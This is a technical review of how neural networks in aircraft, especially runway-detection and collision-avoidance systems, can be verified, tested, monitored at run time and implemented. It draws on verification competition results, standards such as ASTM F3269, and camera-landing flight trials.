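| Network | Input values | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
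|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of a query depends on more than the network's size. Some of the VGG-16 queries let only one pixel change, while those for the much smaller transformers let every pixel change by 1/255. For a simplified object detector, the winner proved in 66 of 72 queries that at least one box would still identify the same object. Landing guidance would also need proof that the detected corners of the runway stay in place. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that Kouvaros and colleagues obtained robustness guarantees for networks that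 find the image points used to calculate an aircraft's position.

Training a network for robustness can also make it less accurate. One network, trained to resist changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the tool proved that the answer was correct and stable for 66.0%. When researchers trained the same design to resist changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

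The tools make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The second-placed tool, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, had none. An authority would need some reason to trust a tool before giving credit for its proofs. The organisers eventually want tools to supply a proof with every claim that a property holds. A simpler program could then check the proof, and developers might need to qualify only that program.

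### Five numbers or a camera image

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers have trained 45 neural networks, with 300 neurons each, to replace its large lookup tables. Each network's inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

With inputs like these, an engineer can write a specification that a pilot can understand. One of the ten standard properties is that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "clear of conflict". A proof covers every such encounter, including those unlike any in the test data. The first attempts at these proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each. Where the property fails, the counterexample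 is a specific encounter that the designer can study.

However, each proof covers a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites a 2022 analysis of the whole loop of advice and aircraft motion, whose title describes the neural network version of an early ACAS Xu prototype as "unsafe".

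Other networks with numerical inputs also allow useful specifications. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate a mechanical part's remaining life from sensor readings. The properties include limits on the estimate for given ranges of readings, and seven tools settled all 62 queries. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes a satellite fault classifier that combines networks with physics-based rules. Verifying the whole algorithm was intractable, so the researchers verified its networks and used the results to support confidence in the rest. They also identified sets of inputs for which the classification is certain.

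An equivalent specification can't be written for a runway camera, because nobody can define a runway in pixels. Local robustness avoids this problem by using the network's output for a chosen image as the reference. If the network misplaces the runway in that image, the proof shows only that it will also misplace it in nearly identical images. Proofs for 10,000 images cover a very small neighbourhood around each one, with no guarantee for the images between them.

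The neighbourhoods also have the wrong shape for many real disturbances. If a camera with a 60-degree field of view produces images 500 pixels wide, turning it by one degree moves the scene about eight pixels. Pixels at the runway's edge may go from pale concrete to dark grass, a change far larger than 1/255. An ε large enough to allow this would also allow images full of random noise, so the tool could prove almost nothing.

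Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, address this by proving robustness to movements of the camera itself. They assume that the scene is flat, as a runway roughly is, so that geometry gives the brightness G of each pixel as a function of the camera's movement κ. They sample this function and fit straight lines above and below it. To make sure that the lines enclose the whole curve, they use a limit L on how fast the brightness can change:

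|G(κ) − G(κ₀)| ≤ L × |κ − κ₀|

This limits how far the curve can stray between samples, and they shift the lines outwards to allow for this. A standard verifier can then use the lines.

On a network designed to inform pilots whether the runway is visible, the method certified only 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of one degree. The network had not been trained for robustness. Failure to certify an image also doesn't mean the network would get it wrong, because the method's linear bounds include some images that no camera movement could produce. But even the successful proofs cover very little of an approach, because an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second travels 10 centimetres in 1.4 milliseconds.

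Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. One set of competition queries concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers joined it to a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 queries about its steering. These proofs hold for the generated images, so a developer would still have to show that the real camera produces similar ones.

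For a runway camera, formal verification can support the FAA's "sensitivity" characteristic and EASA's objective on small input changes. It does not replace a design review, which would establish that the network finds runways by a sound method.

### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as an alternative to code coverage, which can reach 100% with a single image:

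neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold ÷ all neurons

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates, as the counterpart of statement coverage. Unlike code coverage, it varies between networks and test sets. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

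Later measures are more detailed. Some divide each neuron's range of values into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others check whether tests push a neuron outside the range seen in training. Surprise coverage compares each test's pattern of activity with the patterns for the training data.

A higher coverage score is useful only if it helps testers find problems, and the evidence that it does is poor. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several measures of test sets with the faults those sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

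*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) examined methods that generate tests to increase coverage. These were less effective than gradient-based methods, which use the network's gradient to change an image in ways that make an error more likely. But retraining with the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-based methods had found, so coverage-based testing may still find problems that the stronger methods leave in place.

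Newer measures can also lack basic properties of a coverage criterion. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a leading measure called Neural Coverage, which is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the score falls even though more tests have been run. The measure's designers proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

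The original neuron coverage avoids these faults, because a neuron stays counted once it has passed the threshold. But engineers can't use an inactive neuron to decide what to test next, as they can with an untested line of code, because nobody knows which requirement the neuron serves or what image would activate it. It might respond to snow, which the testers forgot to include, or to something that never occurs at an airport.

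### What the network relies on

Interpretability aims to connect a network's internal values to things that people recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* applies it to a network that finds the four corners of a runway. The researchers argue that an acceptable network must at least distinguish content, such as runway edges and markings, from style, such as haze or the colours of a particular simulator. Its answers should depend mainly on content.

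Their network divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A final stage with only about 1,500 parameters turns these descriptions into the positions of the corners. The researchers kept this stage small so that the network had to do nearly all the work of finding the runway when producing the patch descriptions, where they could study it.

The network's training set contained approach images from four sources, each with a different appearance, and its test set contained 47,472 images. The median error was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4. For a typical approach, an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the flight path.

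To interpret the 384 numbers, the researchers looked for recurring patterns in them. An algorithm found 512 such patterns, which they call atoms, and approximated each patch description z as a combination of at most eight:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight of the x values different from zero

Each d is an atom, and each x is that atom's strength in the patch. These combinations accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the descriptions.

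The researchers then measured how often each atom was active in images from each source. They labelled the half with the steadiest rates "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". Example patches supported the labels: contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and stylistic ones to textures and rendering flaws. Finally, they scored the final stage's reliance on each atom:

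reliance on atom j = ‖W dⱼ‖ × average of |xⱼ|

The first factor measures how strongly the final stage's parameters W respond to the atom, and the second measures how strongly the atom appears on average. Contentful atoms accounted for 82% of the total.

This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of quality. The researchers trained a second version of the network from random starting values, without the general image training that the first had received. Its median error was 3.2 pixels, about two-thirds larger than the first version's, but its contentful share was 80%, statistically indistinguishable from the first version's 82%. The researchers acknowledge that a reviewer who had only the contentful shares could not tell which network was better.

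The labels also have a weakness, because anything that appears equally often in all four sources counts as content. If every source had clear skies or bright approach lights, an atom that responded to either would qualify. The score also reflects the size of the final stage's weights. The researchers did not remove individual atoms to see how the answers changed, and they leave such causal tests for future work.

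The atoms are also used in a monitor that decides whether the network has enough information to rely on. The monitor needs only 34 of the 512 atoms, of which 78% are contentful. It rejects an image by default, and each active atom can only make acceptance more likely. Given one image with a runway and one without, it scores the runway image higher about 96% of the time. The images without a runway were crops of the same scenes with all four runway corners out of frame, which is probably an easier test than a runway half hidden by fog.

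The researchers describe their results as the first concrete evidence of the kind EASA's guidance asks for about a system's internal picture of its situation. They present the separation of content from style as necessary but not sufficient. They also claim that a certification reviewer could inspect the evidence directly, which is reasonable for the example patches, since these might reveal an obvious dependence on the wrong feature. To support a certification decision, the method would need an advance specification of which features the network should use and evidence that the atoms stay stable when developers retrain the network.

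### Turning the trained model into aircraft code

Ordinary software assurance applies most directly after training, when engineers have to reproduce the finished model on the aircraft's computer. Delseny and colleagues set implementation aside in their 2021 white paper, although they noted concerns about rounding and response times. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains how to reproduce a trained model in line with the draft standard ED-324.

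They start with the model in the software used for training and export it to ONNX, a widely used open format that lists every operation, the order in which data pass between operations, and all the trained parameters. The ONNX file becomes the model description, from which a code generator produces a C program. A compiler then translates the program for the aircraft's processor.

The model description completely specifies the calculation, so programmers can trace code to it, review the code and test it under DO-178C. But the trace does not extend from the model description to any requirement about runways.

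The two models will seldom give exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each operation, so even the order of an addition matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of description, each more exact than the last:

- **Mathematics:** the formulas, with ideal numbers.
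- **Number format:** how many bits each value has, and what happens when a result is too large.
- **Order of operations:** every addition and multiplication in sequence.
- **Execution:** which hardware unit performs each operation and how it rounds.

Matching the training software at the last level would give identical results, but engineers would have to reconstruct the inner workings of that software, which changes regularly. Valot and colleagues therefore propose a less strict condition, under which an implementation preserves the model's semantics if it follows the description and still meets every performance requirement that the trained model met.

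To show this, the developer reserves part of each permitted error for the implementation. Let f be the true answer, f₁ the trained model's answer and f₂ the aircraft program's answer. Then

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|

If the trained model's largest error is 0.55 and the requirement allows 1.0, the implementation can add up to about 0.45 of further error. Valot and colleagues derive similar margins for other measures, and the strictest one applies. For object detectors, they shift the corners of the predicted box by the full margin in the worst direction and calculate how much it would still overlap the true box.

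They tried the method on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from 20 measurements. The strictest requirement allowed the two models to differ by at most 0.008. On an embedded processor with 32-bit numbers, the largest difference across 4,288 samples was 0.0000007, less than one ten-thousandth of that limit. They also tried shorter number formats on an ordinary server.

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008 |
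|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16, fewer digits but a wider range) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

These results show that a developer who rounds a network's numbers to save processing time cannot assume that it will still meet its requirements. The results do not apply directly to a runway camera's network, which may be much larger and may tolerate rounding better or worse.

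ONNX leaves some details of its operations undefined, and a working group is preparing a stricter version for safety-related uses. The weight estimator uses an operation that none of the open-source code generators considered by Valot and colleagues could handle, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for critical software. Engineers need to review a conversion tool's output against the original model unless the tool is qualified or has enough service experience.

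Comparing the two models requires no labels, so a developer can run both on any number of camera images and look for the largest difference. But Valot and colleagues used only their test samples, and they note that a larger difference could occur on other inputs. They suggest that future work could prove the limit or estimate the probability of exceeding it.

Such a proof would also help developers apply formal verification results to the program on the aircraft, since many verification tools assume exact arithmetic. Suppose a tool proves that, for every image in a set, the score for "runway" exceeds the score for "no runway" by at least 0.01. If each score computed on the aircraft differs from the exact score by less than 0.005, the decision stays the same. The developer would have to prove that this limit holds for every image in the set, because comparing scores on a sample of images cannot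 establish it.

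## Monitors and backups around the network

A developer who cannot show that a network is reliable enough for a safety-critical function can try to limit the harm its errors cause. The network stays at a low assurance level, while simpler components developed to a high assurance level monitor it and take over when something goes wrong. Engineers call this run-time assurance because it operates during flight.

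### The parts of a run-time assurance system

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998. In this design, a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified controller is ready to take over. Lui Sha, who applied this to aerospace in 2001, called it "using simplicity to control complexity".

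The standards organisation ASTM International made the pattern a standard, F3269. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The committee wrote it with drones in mind, but it may also suit some functions on crewed aircraft. The last column below applies the standard's parts to a camera-guided landing.

| Part | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
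| Complex function | Does the task, without having met the usual development standards | The network and the software that calculates the aircraft's position |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other safety parts use them | Discards late or corrupted GPS messages |
| Safety monitor | Looks for signs that the aircraft will leave its safe range | Compares the camera's position with GPS |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output at a time | Connects the autopilot to the camera guidance or to the backup |
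| Recovery function (the backup) | Keeps the aircraft safe | Breaks off the landing and climbs away, a manoeuvre called a go-around |

The designer sets two limits. The system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one, so the inner one triggers the switch to the backup early enough to prevent that. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 15 metres of the runway's centreline and could drift sideways at 2 metres a second. If the monitor needs one second to detect the drift and the backup needs two more to stop it, the aircraft could move another six metres. The monitor must therefore trigger the switch no more than nine metres from the centreline.

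If the aircraft comes back inside the inner limit, the monitor can return control to the camera. Otherwise the backup keeps control. The designer must prevent rapid switching between the two.

F-16 fighters already carry a system of this kind, in which the complex function is the pilot. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. It needs only the aircraft's motion and the terrain as inputs, not the reason for the pilot's actions. A perception network is harder to monitor, because the monitor must check whether a runway position is right without having the true position for comparison.

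### How much assurance the network still needs

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the complex function's task would normally require. If a false position could be catastrophic, all three need level A. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that a learned component "may still contain surprises", but that this arrangement keeps them from affecting safety. That is true only if the monitor detects every dangerous surprise in time.

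Brat and Pai (2023) are more cautious in their NASA recommendations, *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*. They keep all the developer's obligations to assure the network, as a further layer of defence. ASTM's standard is meant for functions that have not gone through the usual process, although ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor design. Brat and Pai reply that designers need an assurance process to find out whether the design is poor.

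ASTM also expects that developers will be able to update the complex function after certification without repeating much of the approval. This would make retraining a network easier, but retraining can replace errors the monitor catches with errors it misses, so the developer would still have to test the new network and the monitor together.

The June 2026 report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assesses run-time assurance and contingency management (planning what the aircraft does when something fails). It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. It also recommends more research on real-time monitoring, so it does not treat existing monitoring methods as sufficient for approval.

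### When the failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose the network gives a false position once in 1,000 uses, and the monitor misses one false position in 1,000. A fault tree would give 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one undetected false position in a million uses. The exact rule is

P(undetected error) = P(network error) × P(monitor misses it, given a network error)

The last factor is the monitor's miss rate on the network's real errors. Developers may have measured a different miss rate, for example by inserting false positions into randomly chosen recordings. The two rates are equal only if the network and the monitor fail independently.

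Fog or glare can break that independence. Suppose one use in 100 is foggy, and fog accounts for half of the network's errors and half of the monitor's misses. In fog, each then fails 5% of the time. Even if they fail independently of each other within the fog, both fail together in

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

of all uses, which is 25 times the fault tree's answer. Both parts still have an average failure rate of one in 1,000, so separate tests would not reveal the problem.

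Sometimes the same cause makes both the network and the monitor fail completely, as when low sun blinds a camera they share. The table shows how the result depends on the fraction of network errors with such a cause. The monitor still misses one in 1,000 of the remaining errors.

| Share of network errors that also defeat the monitor | Undetected errors per use | Improvement over the network alone |
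|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 times |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91 times |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| 100% | 1 × 10⁻³ | None |

Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the monitor and the backup should keep working in conditions that make the main function fail. Fog does not affect a GPS receiver, so in this respect a GPS cross-check is a better monitor than a second camera.

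Testing is a slow way to prove that a monitor's failures are independent of the network's, as it is for separately written versions of a program. Supporting a claim that the monitor misses only one network error in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials, each of which must be a real network error. If the network makes one error in 1,000 landings, a fleet of 100 aircraft each landing four times a day would need about 20 years to collect 3,000 errors, so the case for independence must again rest mainly on the design.

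### Checking the runway's shape

A monitor can use the fact that a runway has a known size and shape. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* describes a network that finds the four corners of a runway and predicts how uncertain it is about each. For each coordinate, it outputs a position μ and a standard deviation σ. The usual loss function for training such a network, where y is the true position, is

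(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ, and the second stops the network from predicting a large σ for every input.

The researchers trained the network on 10,093 runway images and tested it on 1,261 others. Three versions of it had average errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels and processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. These results cover only part of the task, because the researchers had already cropped each image to an area containing the runway. In the version they studied further, the predicted uncertainties matched the actual errors well but were slightly too small, and they suggest increasing the predicted uncertainties by about 20% for safety-critical use.

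Predicted uncertainty is not enough by itself, because a network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image. The researchers therefore added a check adapted from GPS receivers, which test whether the signals from several satellites are consistent. It has four steps:

1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners.
2. Calculate where the runway's real corners would appear from there.
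3. Divide each difference from the network's answer by its σ, square the results and add them up, with a correction for the fitting in step 1.
4. Reject the answer if the total s is too large.

Four corners supply eight coordinates, and estimating position and orientation uses six degrees of freedom, which leaves two. If the errors follow the predicted distributions, a threshold of s therefore has a false-alarm probability of e^(−s/2). A threshold of 13.8 would reject one good answer in 1,000.

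In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fits both that end and the correctly placed near end. The researchers applied the same error to all the evaluation images, and the totals were clearly separate from those for normal outputs. They did not report detection or false-alarm rates, or test other kinds of fault.

The check can't detect an error that looks like a movement of the aircraft. If the network marks a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners fit perfectly and the total is close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated and fails completely if they are perfectly correlated. GPS could reveal this mistake, because its position would differ from the one computed from the corners by the distance between the runways. Inertial sensors could also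 help by supplying the aircraft's orientation. The corners would then have to determine only three unknowns, which leaves five coordinates for checking.

### Unfamiliar images and disagreeing cameras

Another kind of monitor checks the input, measuring how much each new image differs from the training images and blocking those that differ too much. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) includes such filters in a hypothetical level A design that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate filter and network. The FAA sponsored the work, which came mainly from GE Aerospace.

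An input filter cannot catch every error, because a network can be wrong about an ordinary image. Paul and colleagues accept that nothing within a single camera's subsystem can detect such an error. They therefore require the flight management system, which receives all three results, to announce a failure when they disagree for ten cycles in a row. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres a second would travel 60 metres before the announcement.

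The three networks could also agree on a wrong answer, for example in the dark. Paul and colleagues considered an existing network trained on simulated images from mornings, afternoons, overcast days and nights. Its average squared error was 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. Darkness would affect all three cameras at once, so their networks would probably become less accurate together. However, the images came from one simulated camera, so they cannot show how often three networks would make the same mistake.

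Paul and colleagues describe the three-camera arrangement as a simple example. They leave open how to define an abnormal image well enough to design the filter, and how to detect a network's failures reliably in operation.

### Conformal prediction

The runway-shape check assumes that errors follow a bell-shaped distribution. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by using measured errors to put a margin around each answer. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies this method to runway detection.

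The developer runs the finished network on n labelled images that played no part in training, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To allow the true answer to fall outside the margin with probability α, the developer uses the error at place (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up, as the margin q. With 999 images and an α of 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. For a new image,

P(the true position is within q of the network's answer) ≥ 1 − α

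This holds for any network, although a poor one will have a wide margin. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new image and the n earlier ones would be equally likely to appear in any order. Independent images from the same conditions satisfy this. If the earlier images come from summer and the new one from winter, the guarantee no longer applies. Successive images from one approach also violate exchangeability, so a developer might treat each whole approach as one example.

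The guarantee holds on average over all conditions. If 1% of images are foggy, the true position could lie outside the margin in every foggy image and the 99% guarantee could still hold. A very small α needs a very large data set, because the place in the list cannot exceed n. For an α of 10⁻⁹, the developer would need 999,999,999 images.

A fixed margin is the same for every image, so it cannot indicate which images are difficult. Developers can divide each error by the network's predicted σ before sorting, which makes the margin wider when the network is less certain. A monitor could then reject any image whose margin is too wide for a safe landing. But the guarantee applies to the error rate across all images, so the rate among accepted images could be higher than α.

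### False alarms and the state of the backup

Frequent checks can produce many false alarms. If a monitor checks each of the 1,800 images in a three-minute approach, and each check independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of rejecting a good answer, the chance of at least one false alarm during the approach is 83%. Requiring several rejections in a row before raising an alarm would reduce this chance but delay the response to a real error.

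Even a much better monitor can give mostly false alarms, because real errors are rare. Suppose the network gives a false position on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor wrongly rejects one good approach in 100. In 100,000 approaches, the monitor would raise about 100 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Crews might start to ignore it, and every unnecessary go-around burns fuel and adds to the work of pilots and controllers. ASTM wants the system's specification to include an acceptable false-alarm rate. Brat and Pai think a higher rate may be tolerable where the danger is greater.

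A false alarm does little harm only if the backup is safe at that moment. A go-around is usually routine from 100 metres up, but an aircraft that has landed and is braking may not have enough runway left to take off again. In the design by Paul and colleagues, losing the steering guidance and receiving misleading guidance are both catastrophic failure conditions. If darkness makes all three filters block their images, the aircraft avoids misleading guidance but loses its steering guidance altogether.

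Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the backup is safe from any state the system could be in when the monitor calls on it. ASTM uses a similar idea to define where the system may operate:

permitted conditions = conditions where a monitor works ∩ conditions where a backup works

Relying on GPS as a cross-check and the pilot as a backup restricts some of the most useful applications of a runway camera. If the aircraft needs the camera because it has lost GPS, it has also lost the cross-check, and the designer must provide another monitor. A pilot can serve as the backup in clear weather, but fog may hide the runway from both the pilot and the camera.

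### Safety nets for a complete list of inputs

Monitoring a network is much easier if the developer can find every error in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) study this case in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for collision avoidance, where networks can replace lookup tables that are too large for aircraft computers. One such table is more than two gigabytes even after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

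A safety net is a small table that lists every input for which the network gives the wrong advice, along with the right advice. To build it, the developer compares the network with the full table at every entry and stores each disagreement. In flight, the computer checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the input is not there. A more accurate network needs a smaller safety net, but even with a poor network the system gives the right advice for every entry in the full table.

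Christensen and colleagues tested this on two simplified, open-source systems. The horizontal one has 40 networks with 53,792 possible inputs each, and the vertical one has nine networks with about 4.1 million each. They compared 120 network designs and trained each five times. They trained and tested on the complete table because the network had to memorise a known list and would never receive an input outside it. Designs with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons worked best and gave the right advice for at least 97% of the inputs. With their safety nets, the horizontal system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original tables and the vertical one more than ten times smaller.

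The combined system is correct for every input listed in the table, but real encounters also fall between those inputs. The horizontal table lists 41 bearings for a full circle, an average of nine degrees apart, and the comparison does not cover the bearings in between. An earlier safety net used formal verification to cover whole regions between listed values, but only for a reduced problem with fixed speeds. The full collision-avoidance systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified ones. A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the original table.

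No one can list every possible camera image. Even the network that Paul and colleagues considered, which takes greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels, has more than 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs, and no existing table gives the correct answer for each.

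## What trials of camera-based landing have measured

Developers have to test on a sample of images because they can't list every image a landing camera might record. Aviation researchers have studied runway detection more than any other perception task, and there are public image sets and published flight trials for it. The image sets and trials differ greatly in how many separate airports and approaches they cover.

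### Runway images from virtual globes

Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, found no open collection of runway images taken from an approaching aircraft, so they made one with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. Their program picks positions and orientations for these views within a cone around the normal approach path. Labelling takes very little work, because someone marks a runway's four corners once on the map and geometry then gives their pixel positions in every image. However, Google does not disclose how it adapts the satellite imagery, so the images may contain artefacts that a network could learn.

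The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 40 airports and 103 real ones from 36 airports, taken from online videos of landings and labelled by hand. The main detection task covers only images with clear daylight and a fully visible runway. The videos do not record the aircraft's position, so the real images can be used to test whether a network finds the runway but not to measure the error in the calculated position.

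*LARD 2.0* is much larger, with about 110,000 synthetic images from 260 of the world's busiest airports. The researchers chose 30 random positions for each of about 980 runways, between 280 and 6,000 metres from the threshold, and rendered the views from them using three virtual globes and two flight simulators. Runway positions differed by metres between these sources, so the researchers trained a detector to find the markings at each runway's end and calculated the runway's corners from its output. A consistent error in that detector would affect both the training and test labels, so the test scores would not reveal it.

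One trial compared versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors, training them on half of the airports and testing them on the other half. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed and false detections. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by a set share of their combined area. One detector scored 0.97 when the required overlap was 50% and 0.81 when it was 75%, so it usually found the runway but was less reliable at placing the box accurately. Safety engineers cannot enter this score in a fault tree because it is not a miss rate.

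A limit of a few degrees in the operational design domain (ODD) is not visible in the image, but it also affects the score. The same detector found 57% of 8,178 runways just outside the nominal approach cone, although it had not been trained to report them. A second version, also trained on such runways, found 95%. Its overall score on runways inside the cone was lower (0.63 compared with 0.70) because its extra detections were counted as false.

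Detectors trained on a single image source often did worse on the others. One trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the other four sources, while training on all five gave the best average result. Moving to a real camera is another change of source, but *LARD 2.0* has no real images to measure its effect. It cites YOLO-RWY, a runway detector whose designers reported gains on both the real and synthetic images in the first LARD data set. The runway-shape monitor's sub-pixel errors were also measured on LARD images, which are mainly synthetic.

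### Daedalean's landing guidance

Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural-network flight software, carried out two projects with EASA between 2019 and 2021. The first used landing guidance as its running example, and the second used detecting other aircraft. The projects mainly produced an analysis of gaps in existing guidance and the W-shaped development process that EASA later adopted.

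A third project, with the FAA, tested the landing system in flight. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with two networks. The first finds the runway in the camera image, and the second measures the runway's geometry in a crop of it. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position from the geometry and the runway's known width. To develop the geometry network, Daedalean used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and about 30,000 synthetic ones. About 85% of each kind went into the training set. Labelling takes about 20 seconds per image, or more than 1,100 hours in total.

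On 31 March 2021, with FAA staff observing, a Cessna 182 carrying a prototype camera-based landing system made 18 approaches in Florida over two flights. Eleven were at Sebastian, an airport in the training data, and seven were at Vero Beach, which was not. Balduzzi and colleagues evaluated the system's guidance from about two nautical miles to 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) from the runway. The system gave guidance all the way to touchdown, but they did not evaluate it over the final 0.3 nautical miles, where a false position would be most dangerous.

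On the first approach, the system detected the runway at 1.9 nautical miles, and its estimates mostly stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track. It measures sideways angles from a point two kilometres beyond the threshold, so at the nearest distance evaluated, a sideways error of 0.3° would be about 13 metres, more than half the width of Sebastian's 23-metre runway. The GPS position was uncertain by about 10 metres, so the flights could not measure errors much smaller than that.

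Several things went wrong:

- **Wrong runway:** on two of the four approaches to one Vero Beach runway, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one.
- **Lost runway:** sharp turns made the system lose the runway for a few seconds, because the slow onboard computer ran the detector only every 1.4 seconds.
- **False runway:** between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges.
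- **Wrong database entry:** an incorrect runway width made the system underestimate its distance and height.
- **Poor light:** FAA pilots reported that the system failed to detect the runway in the evening when they could see it themselves.

The main text and an appendix give inconsistent accounts of the first problem. According to the main text, the system's estimates were so uncertain that it gave no guidance. The appendix appears to describe the same two approaches, though it seems to number the flights in the opposite order. It says that the system tracked something outside the runway and gave erroneous guidance because Daedalean had not yet finished the check for unfamiliar images. The project's own hazard assessment for a pilot's display rates a loss of guidance as minor and wrong guidance without a warning as major.

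Balduzzi and colleagues also measured the geometry network's errors on stored images. The table gives an example from partway through training, for the position of the runway threshold in the image. If the network's predicted uncertainties were right, about 68% of errors would fall within one predicted standard deviation.

| Images kept out of training | Median error (pixels) | Error exceeded in 5% of images (pixels) | Within one predicted standard deviation |
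|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Real, chosen at random from the same approaches as the training images | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Real, separate approaches at Valkaria, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Real, separate approaches at Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Real, runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error was about ten times larger on new runways than on near-copies of the training images, and the network's predicted uncertainty on new runways was far too low. A monitor that relied only on this uncertainty would therefore be weakest where the network was least accurate. Because the network was trained on both synthetic and real images, the difference between the first two rows does not measure how well a network transfers from synthetic to real images.

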